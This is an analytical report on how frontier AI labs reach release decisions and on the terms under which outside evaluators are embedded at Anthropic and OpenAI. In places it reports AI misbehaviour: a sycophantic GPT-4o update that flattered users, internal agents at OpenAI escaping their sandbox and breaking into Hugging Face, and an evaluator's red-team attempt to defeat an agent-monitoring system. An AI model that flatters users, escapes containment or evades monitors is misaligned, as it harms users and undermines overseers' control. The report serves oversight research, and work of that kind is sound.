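Informants' identities are hard to protect in small teams. Szymanski and colleagues identify speakers by job title, so each of the three developers can tell what the other two said. Wu does not name the organisation but cites its director's book by title, which could identify it, although the people he describes had consented in writing to publication.

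In all four studies the observer belonged to the team or worked for the organisation, which probably explains why they saw so much. The studies therefore don't show whether an AI developer would admit someone who came only to watch.

### What would change at a frontier lab

These studies show that participant observation works in AI development teams. Observers could record how the teams turned a vague aim into a measure, chose who would apply it and decided which shortcuts were acceptable. Safety evaluation involves similar choices, but frontier labs differ from these teams in size, secrecy and stakes.

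Szymanski could keep up with three developers, but no observer could follow all the work at Anthropic from a desk. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026, according to company figures quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, and an observer could attend those meetings. But agents now summarise and analyse evaluation results, and the people at such a meeting may not have seen the original results.

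Pistillo and colleagues also find that companies' disclosures of how much they delegate to agents are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own measures. Wu could not take away copies of most technical material even from an organisation that trains diplomats, and a frontier lab has far more to protect.

People speak more openly when less is at stake. A bad answer from the university's chatbot might spoil a seminar, and its developers lost little by admitting that they had skipped a check. A similar admission at a frontier lab could interest regulators, competitors and courts. The teaching experts trusted the university project because colleagues ran it, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial one.

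### The search for fieldwork inside a frontier lab

Five searches on 6 December 2026 found no academic study based on participant observation inside a frontier lab. Two searches covered a preprint server, two covered the web and one covered the news. Four of the five included the names OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. None included other labs' names or covered thesis databases or book catalogues, so such a study may exist.

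The closest study found was an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). They observed the wider AI safety community through its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks and a shared jargon that gave the community influence but might also encourage its members to think alike. *Going public* (2023) studied commercial AI labs, but through 12 interviews, nine of them with people who worked there. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whose work Qureshi describes, goes to the AI industry's parties and conferences and interviews people off the record. Vendrov's *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) is a former employee's account of life inside a lab, but Vendrov wrote down very little at the time.

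Secrecy may not be the only reason for the gap, because AI safety researchers rarely study people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 93.8 per cent relied on automated measurements, while about one per cent studied people. It is also not known how many ethnographers have asked a frontier lab for access.

Anthropic already employs social researchers who, according to its *Societal Impacts* page, study how its Claude models affect the way people think, work and relate to one another. For one project, they collected answers from nearly 81,000 users on their hopes and fears about AI. The team's stated subject does not include how their own colleagues decide to release a model.

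## How safety tests lead to a release decision

Company documents show the steps between training a model and releasing it, and who has formal authority over those steps. They show much less about how people reach a judgement at each one. Two decisions are unusually well documented. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days, and in April 2026, Anthropic decided to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

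### From a trained model to its launch

A company usually releases a model to its own staff before customers, so it has at least two release decisions to make. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's precautions by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. For internal use, it tests their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, and monitors them closely. For public release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders have little oversight of internal use, even though staff may rely on a model to generate training data or evaluate other models.

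Staff first have to choose the tests. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets thresholds for four dangers: a model might help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, sabotage an organisation that relies on it, or greatly speed up research in fields such as AI itself. But the policy does not prescribe the tests, because Anthropic thinks it cannot yet say in much detail which ones will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

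A danger missing from such a list may get no test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

Staff then decide which version of the model to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes tests on several snapshots, which are copies saved at different points in training. The company also tested a version without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. For automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge, Anthropic reported the highest score from any version. Trials with human participants take longer, so the company ran them on an earlier snapshot. Staff chose that snapshot partly based on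 what they knew about how the versions differed, and later used automated scores to check that it was about as capable as the final model. The system card explains this reasoning but doesn't show whether anyone on the team disagreed with it.

When a result is unclear, a company can test further. OpenAI did this when it thought its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September 2026 that, after more evaluations, the company had concluded that Astra was at that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had classified as Critical, and the classification meant that it needed stronger safeguards.

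Sometimes the rule is unclear as well as the result. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" a well-supported team develop them. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, the threshold already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make people more productive in general. It interpreted the threshold as meaning help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, concluded that the model fell short, and expected to revise the wording. Since July, the threshold has been whether a model could substitute for scarce experts.

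Anthropic's interpretation is reasonable, since a threshold that every useful model crosses would be useless. But the company interpreted its own rule while it had a model to assess under that rule. The published documents give the old wording, the ruling and the new wording. An observer could have heard which other interpretations people proposed, and whether anyone asked what the company would have had to give up under the stricter one.

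Safeguards also cost money and use computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. Researchers and product teams want the same computers, so they have a reason to argue about how much monitoring is enough.

At Anthropic, experts on each danger write up their findings, ask colleagues for comments and pass the material to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer decides how the new model changes the company's latest Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers from all its models. The company publishes the results in a system card. After a launch, staff watch how people use the model and may restrict or withdraw it. Under its policy, Anthropic must also use later Risk Reports to review some decisions to use new models internally,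 explaining how it made them and whether they still appear reasonable. These reviews could be very useful to a researcher, although the company is reviewing itself.

Important decisions increasingly come before there is a finished model to test. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general halt to AI development but argues for slowing it down.

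News reports differ on what Anthropic did. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training the next frontier model, and a similar step by OpenAI. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These are different decisions, and a researcher who attended only release meetings might see neither.

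### Who recommends, decides and oversees

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this version, the company's experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it.

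The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This independence matters because the officer interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and helps make the decisions it covers.

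OpenAI's April 2025 framework separates the roles more clearly. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so these roles may have changed. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, when a model nears a threshold, the plan for it goes to internal councils for approval. The framework gives examples of suitable councils but does not assign the decision to any one of them, though later revisions may have changed this.

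Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Anthropic was the only company to describe a dedicated risk officer's role in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The study assessed written commitments from before Anthropic's 2026 revision, and a company's actual arrangements may be better or worse than those it publishes.

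Even a team's existence can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. Both could be partly right if the company moved people or duties without abolishing the team. A resident observer would know who actually ran the tests before and after July.

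### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already changed its personality and helpfulness several times since launching it in May 2024. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

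OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, explains how the company reviewed such updates. Staff first ran the model through standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also talked to it in what they called "vibe checks". The company then ran safety tests, which focused mostly on people who might use the model to do harm. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

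Only some of these results could stop a launch. OpenAI called the main safety tests "blocking", but it used tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. These labels for tests, like the labels for news that Tuchman studied, may depend partly on practical matters. It is fairly easy to write a test with a pass mark for malicious requests, but excessive agreeableness is harder to define.

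The standard tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged during hands-on testing. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed these misgivings and began the launch on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

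OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". Its account is frank but short, and the company wrote it to explain its own public failure. The table below lists what else a researcher could have learned at each step.

| Step | An interview could reveal | Internal documents could reveal | An observer could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | Why research on emotional reliance had not yet led to a launch test | Which tests were compulsory, and since when | Whether anyone proposed a test for sycophancy, and who would have had to build it |
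| Hands-on testing | What "slightly off" meant to the person who said it | The testers' comments, with dates | How firmly testers spoke, and how colleagues responded |
| A/B test | Why staff took users' approval as a sign of quality | The results and the number of users | How long people discussed the figures compared with the testers' comments |
| Decision | What each person feared from a delay | Who approved the launch, and the reasons they gave | Whether anyone argued for waiting, and when the argument ended |
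| Release notes | Why staff expected the update to seem minor | Earlier drafts of the notes | Which doubts people left out, and who suggested it |
| Withdrawal | When each person first became worried | Complaints, usage figures and the times of each change | Who needed convincing over the weekend, and what convinced them |
| New rules | What staff think the lesson was | The revised launch requirements | Whether a tester's unease delays a later update |

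The decision is the hardest step to reconstruct. OpenAI describes a choice between good test results and the testers' subjective warnings, as if people had weighed one against the other. They may have, but the warnings may also have been one line in a long summary, and people may have seen them as a reason to delay only after users began to complain. Hindsight may have made the choice look clearer than it was. An agenda or minutes that listed delay as an option would support OpenAI's version, and an observer's notes could show how seriously people considered delaying.

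An observer might also have missed the danger. Expert testers knew the model far better than a visiting sociologist could, and they still did not identify the problem as sycophancy. The observer might have written down "feels slightly off" and not followed it up.

It also matters how often testers said such things. The managers had some reason to discount the remark if someone felt uneasy before every update and most of the updates turned out well, but they had good reason to stop if unease was rare. An observer who had watched only the April launch could not have known which was true, but someone who spent an afternoon reading the testers' written comments on all of OpenAI's earlier updates might have found out.

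OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an early trial for volunteers. The promise gives testers' impressions more weight, but staff still have to judge how uneasy a tester must be before the company postpones a launch. Fieldwork would be a good way to study this judgment, because staff will probably work it out case by case and may never write down a rule.

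### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable and worried that it might damage the company's own systems. So for the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February 2026. Further testing showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

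These abilities could help defenders repair software and criminals attack it. On 7 April, six weeks after staff got access, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to partner organisations for defensive work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the resulting consortium, Project Glasswing, whose members include Amazon Web Services. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model that was not generally available.

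Anthropic writes in a footnote to the system card that its decision to restrict the model did not result from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Hacking is not one of the policy's four dangers, and Anthropic concluded in its assessment under the policy that catastrophic risk remained low. We therefore cannot tell from the formal roles who decided to restrict the model. The GPT-4o decision also concerned a problem that OpenAI had reviewed less formally than its tracked safety risks. In both cases, an observer who attended only the official risk review might have missed the most important discussion.

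The system card gives a clear reason for the restriction but little detail about how people decided on it. They presumably considered other options, such as a general release with stronger filters, a longer delay or no release, but the card doesn't compare them. Limited access gave up sales, but it brought publicity and gave some large organisations an early look at the model. Interviews could explore whether such considerations came up, while an observer could note when they did and whether they changed anyone's mind.

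Anthropic was more open about weaknesses in its evidence. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the tests with objective scores that those tests could no longer measure its limits. The company had to rely more on performance trends and staff reports of what the model did well or badly, which it called "inherently subjective". The model had improved faster than earlier trends predicted. Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research, but was less confident in that conclusion than for any previous model. It also disclosed that, late in the evaluation, it had found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model and to place too much trust in monitoring the model's written reasoning.

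An observer could have learned how late those discoveries came and what people then did about the timetable. An observer might also have learned whether the 24-hour review lasted a day because the tests needed that long or because colleagues would wait no longer. The published account is consistent with both explanations.

According to Anthropic's documents, the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February, the day staff got access to the model, and a minor revision followed on 2 April, five days before the public announcement. Some of the people rewriting the policy may already have known what the new model could do, though the timing may be a coincidence, since companies prepare new policies over months. An interviewer could ask them, and a researcher who had attended the meetings about both the policy and the model would know whether anyone mentioned the model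 while discussing the policy.

### A newspaper's day and a film's development

Work on a model update follows much the same order as work on a daily newspaper. At a newspaper, editors assign stories, reporters gather material, and other editors question and cut what they write. Senior editors rank the stories at a news meeting, and discussion stops at the deadline. At a lab, somebody assigns the tests, evaluators run them, colleagues question the results, and a smaller group weighs a summary before a planned launch. The people who write that summary may influence the outcome as much as those who vote on it. Lower-ranking editors at The New York Times had this kind of influence when they reshaped a story before the front-page meeting.

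A new frontier model is more like a film. A studio may develop a script for years before an executive approves the budget, and making the film takes many more months. By the time preview audiences see it, the studio has spent most of the money and may have booked the advertising. Executives can still change the ending or delay the release, but cancelling gets harder as the work goes on. Companies that commit computing power to a large training run are in a similar position, which is one reason to study the decision to start training as well as the decision to release.

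Deadlines affect all three kinds of work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that people increasingly make training and deployment decisions under time pressure, but does not measure this. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic corrected two model names, removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model and updated an outside organisation's findings. These corrections, of a kind newspapers often print, may be a small sign of the same pressure, or only of the card's length.

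The three trades also depend on experienced people making quick judgements that they can't fully explain. OpenAI says its expert testers have absorbed the company's written guide to model behaviour, and admits that their work involves "judgment and taste". An editor might describe news sense in the same words. A researcher who watched many such judgements could work out what testers mean when they say a model seems "off".

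Departments also bargain with each other. Newspaper desks compete for space on the front page, and a film's director, producers and marketing staff may want different cuts. At a lab, safety staff need time and computing power that other teams also want. The bargaining may be friendly, and much of it may happen before a meeting, when people decide what is worth asking for.

Film studios and AI companies both test their products on an audience, but they should read the results differently. When preview audiences disliked the ending of the 1987 film *Fatal Attraction*, the studio shot another. Pleasing the audience is a large part of a commercial film's purpose, so the reaction was good evidence of whether the ending worked. With GPT-4o, users' approval was part of the problem, because a sycophantic model can do well in a test of what people like by telling them what they want to hear. A researcher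 used to film studios might take a while to see why good audience scores were a warning.

### Where the comparison weakens

An observer who spent a year in an AI lab might see too few launches to tell a habit from an exception. A newspaper holds hundreds of front-page meetings a year, while OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the model's first year, and entirely new models arrive less often. The rules also change. Anthropic revised the third version of its policy four times in less than five months, so two of its decisions from the same spring may have followed different versions of the text.

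An observer could study the smaller decisions behind a launch, which recur much more often than the final release meeting. Staff choose a model snapshot, rerun a test, explain away an odd score or decide that a manager needs to see a result. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments separately before combining them into an update. Someone who had followed 50 of these smaller decisions would understand a good deal about the final meetings, even after attending only two or three.

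Some of this discussion probably takes place in private messages and comments on shared documents, which secrecy and contracts may keep an observer from seeing. During the early internal use of Mythos Preview, some of Anthropic's evidence about alignment came from casual reports by staff, which a researcher watching the test team might have missed.

A lack of technical knowledge hinders an ethnographer more in an AI lab than it did in newsrooms. Any attentive visitor can follow an argument about whether a broadband announcement deserves the front page. Mythos Preview did well on most automated tests of biological knowledge, but on one it scored below two older, less capable Claude models. If the evaluators had spent two minutes on that result and moved on, an observer without technical training could not have told whether they were careless or had recognised a familiar fault in the test.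 Pairing the ethnographer with someone who understands the evaluations would help, although that person might share the evaluators' assumptions.

AI agents now do some of the work that an observer would hope to watch. In its risk assessment for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and it assessed the danger that a model might alter the results of safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", so a model was one of the reviewers of an assessment of the risks from such models. The model may catch mistakes that tired colleagues would miss, and Anthropic disclosed its role, but researchers can't interview the model about its review afterwards as they could interview an editor.

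Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-written safety documents can look coherent although nobody fully understands them. A good document used to be evidence that its authors had thought the problem through, but that may no longer be true. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone. An observer at a release meeting could collect rougher evidence of this understanding by noting who could answer an unexpected question and who could only point to the report.

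The observer would need records to study the agents' own work. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour. If the company does this, some of its work will be recorded in far more detail than a conversation between two editors ever was. A researcher would still need permission to read the logs, and there would probably be too many to read without another AI model's help.

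## Who is let into frontier labs and on what terms

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let a few outsiders work inside their companies as embedded evaluators. These evaluators belong to other organisations but can use some of a lab's internal systems, read some of its documents or question some of its staff. Although they came to test models and safeguards, their terms of entry are the best guide to what a frontier lab will let a visitor see.

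### Testing without entering the building

Outside organisations have mostly tested frontier models over the internet, before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, lists its work of this type in *Scheming research*. In July 2026, for example, it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and compared the model with other recent OpenAI models.

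OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms that external testers agreed to. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. OpenAI offered all of them payment, which some declined, and the payment never depended on the results. Excerpts from the contracts show that confidentiality covered anything a tester discovered by using a model that was still unreleased, as well as the terms of the contract. Testers bound by that wording needed OpenAI's permission to disclose those terms.

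Companies have also let outsiders read documents. In February and March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions. METR could therefore take the redacted passages into account when judging the argument, but it saw only what the company's staff had written down.

### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

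In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks working at Anthropic, trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The visit was a one-off, with only a tentative plan for another.

Working inside the company helped because some of the evaluator's findings depended on knowing details of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR considered one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who lacked that knowledge. An outsider with access only to the model would have had no monitoring system to test, and one who tested a copy could not have been sure it matched the original.

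METR gave Anthropic the full 26-page report, but only some of METR's own staff received a copy, and theirs was redacted. The evaluator's colleagues would normally check the work, so confidentiality limited that check as well as what the public could read. METR's published account describes no formal procedure for escalating a concern if Anthropic had refused to act on it. In at least one case Anthropic did act, fixing a bug within a day.

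### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed-off environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI in July and August to investigate the agents' behaviour. They had planned to spend two days on site, but after they found limitations in early versions of their report, OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days.

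According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators used their access to ask how OpenAI had compiled the data they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. No small team could read that much in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 in model credits.

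OpenAI did not let the investigators query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The published report explains these limits and how much the redactions mattered, so readers can tell roughly where evidence is missing.

### The September pledges

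In September, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues describe his proposal, an outside team would have ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic could remove information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

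OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes him calling "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support for embedded assessments.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord on superintelligence that President Trump called "morally binding". One of its four commitments was that companies would partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. This commitment is weaker than Altman's, because a company could meet it by hiring an auditor who never entered the building.

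"Employee-like" access needs a definition because no ordinary employee of a frontier lab can open every file. Charnock and colleagues take it to mean the access given to staff who do similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers. An evaluator with this access would see a great deal about how a model behaves, but not necessarily the company's finances or its negotiations with customers.

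In October, Anthropic named METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture in an announcement about outside assessment. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about the company's use of AI to speed up its model development. The assessment made some people in the field worry about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful models on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

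### OpenAI's four outside teams

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two were new to this kind of work at OpenAI. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

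In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collects OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators and reactions to them. He quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the people responsible for the work.

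Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI is the longest of those with a published duration. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

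Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

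METR plans two assessments. The first is a search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed resources. The second, which the two sides had agreed on only provisionally, is a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A team whose main job is to help a company's researchers has a different purpose from one that reports on them to the public.

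### What Transluce agreed to

Transluce published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The announcement appeared on 13 November, before the work began, so readers can compare the eventual report with what the team expected to be able to do.

For six weeks from early December, some Transluce staff were to work on site at OpenAI and judge the scope and quality of the company's alignment tests. They would have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and could read the models' unedited reasoning and run some of their own tests on them. They could also see selected OpenAI tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. Transluce's list of what its staff could access does not include meetings or internal chat.

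Transluce says this access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its staff can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Readers could learn about the company as well as the assessment from a list of refusals, particularly if several evaluators kept such lists and OpenAI refused them the same things.

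OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team in advance and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot. OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace. Refusing a fee removes one reason to please OpenAI, but Transluce still needs the company's agreement to return in early 2027 for the broader assessment it hopes to do.

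Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This resembles the 2025 contracts, which treated discoveries about unreleased models as confidential. The public report therefore cannot cover one of a lab's main release decisions, whether to let its own staff use a model.

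The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that process fails, it can approach the committee directly. The committee will learn things about internal models that the public will not, and outsiders may never know what it did with that information.

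The table compares the four arrangements with the fullest published terms. A dash means the table gives no information on that point, though the parties may still have had an agreement about it.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | July and August 2026 | Announced November 2026 | From early December 2026 |
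| People | One | — | Six | — |
| Duration | Three weeks | Six days on site | Four months | Six weeks |
| Systems and records | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Transcripts and message-board entries; no queries to the model involved | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Staff and meetings | — | Questions about the data | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before others talk in substance | A contact at OpenAI; no meetings listed |
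| Payment | — | — | — | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Approval of personnel | — | — | — | OpenAI approves each person |
| Redaction | Full report to Anthropic, redacted version to some METR staff | Any non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
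| Escalation | No formal route described | — | — | OpenAI contact, executives, then board committee |

The evaluator METR says that the companies it works with have given it access and tokens (the units in which developers measure use of a model), and that it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An organisation that refused all fees could still find it hard to work without such help.

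Evaluators and lab staff also come from the same small field. Mikita Balesni, one of three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had been a founding member of Apollo Research, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Such connections can help evaluators understand what they are looking at, but they can also make it awkward to criticise former colleagues or possible future employers. OpenAI's November protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

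### GovAI's case for attending meetings

In September 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, made the fullest proposal for embedded assessments. In it, Charnock and colleagues divide what an evaluator might use into infrastructure, documents and people. Access to people would include interviews, questionnaires and demonstrations, as well as attending key meetings and reading internal messaging channels such as Slack.

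They give several reasons for this. Staff who build a safety system know things about it that nobody has written down, and may know where it is weak. An evaluator who hears from them can compare the company's formal account with their experience and be more confident that nobody is withholding something important. Meetings "can reveal how deployment, escalation, and incident decisions are made", so an evaluator who attends them can find out whether people follow the written procedure.

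This is close to Becker and Geer's 1957 argument that an observer can check what people say against what they do. A lab may find this version more persuasive than a sociologist's because it comes from people who want better risk assessments.

The proposal also allows for reactivity. Employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluator cannot see. They may also tell the evaluator about concerns they have not raised with their managers. Charnock and colleagues list such disclosures among the risks that developers see in personnel access, although an evaluator would benefit from them. Messaging channels pose a more practical problem because they mix safety matters with personal information and commercial strategy.

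Documents could be nearly as revealing. The proposal's examples include board minutes, records of deployment decisions and information about how a company decides that a model is safe for internal use. A lab's lawyers might object that a court could later demand anything the company had shared. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

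GovAI recommends that evaluators be present continuously, since a lab's models and monitoring change too quickly for occasional visits to give lasting assurance. The developer would have to give evaluators any relevant information they asked for or tell them its specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and say whether redactions affected their conclusions. A senior employee would have to oversee the developer's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body.

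Other industries offer precedents for placing outsiders inside companies. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a federal inspector must be continuously present when a slaughterhouse prepares animals for human food. Bank supervisors keep staff permanently at the largest American banks. These inspectors have legal authority, whereas an embedded evaluator at a frontier lab is there at the company's invitation. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company may be less willing to invite evaluators who can report it to the government.

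A long stay could also make evaluators too friendly with the staff. The proposal suggests rotating them or having colleagues outside the lab review their findings. It also discusses unannounced visits, which would give a company less time to tidy its documents or prepare its employees. These are hard to arrange, though, when every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop.

GovAI wants evaluators in meetings, but its minimum programme covers the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. An evaluator would listen to a discussion mainly for what it revealed about one of these. How the participants reached agreement would matter if it had left a fault in a safeguard, but the evaluator would not study it for its own sake.

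### Objections to OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's November agreements fall well short of GovAI's proposal, and critics quickly compared them with Altman's pledge. In NPR's report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

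Von Arx argues that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She says "nobody has access to internal Slack", and finds it hard to imagine an employee who could not read the company's chat and could discuss its work only with approved colleagues.

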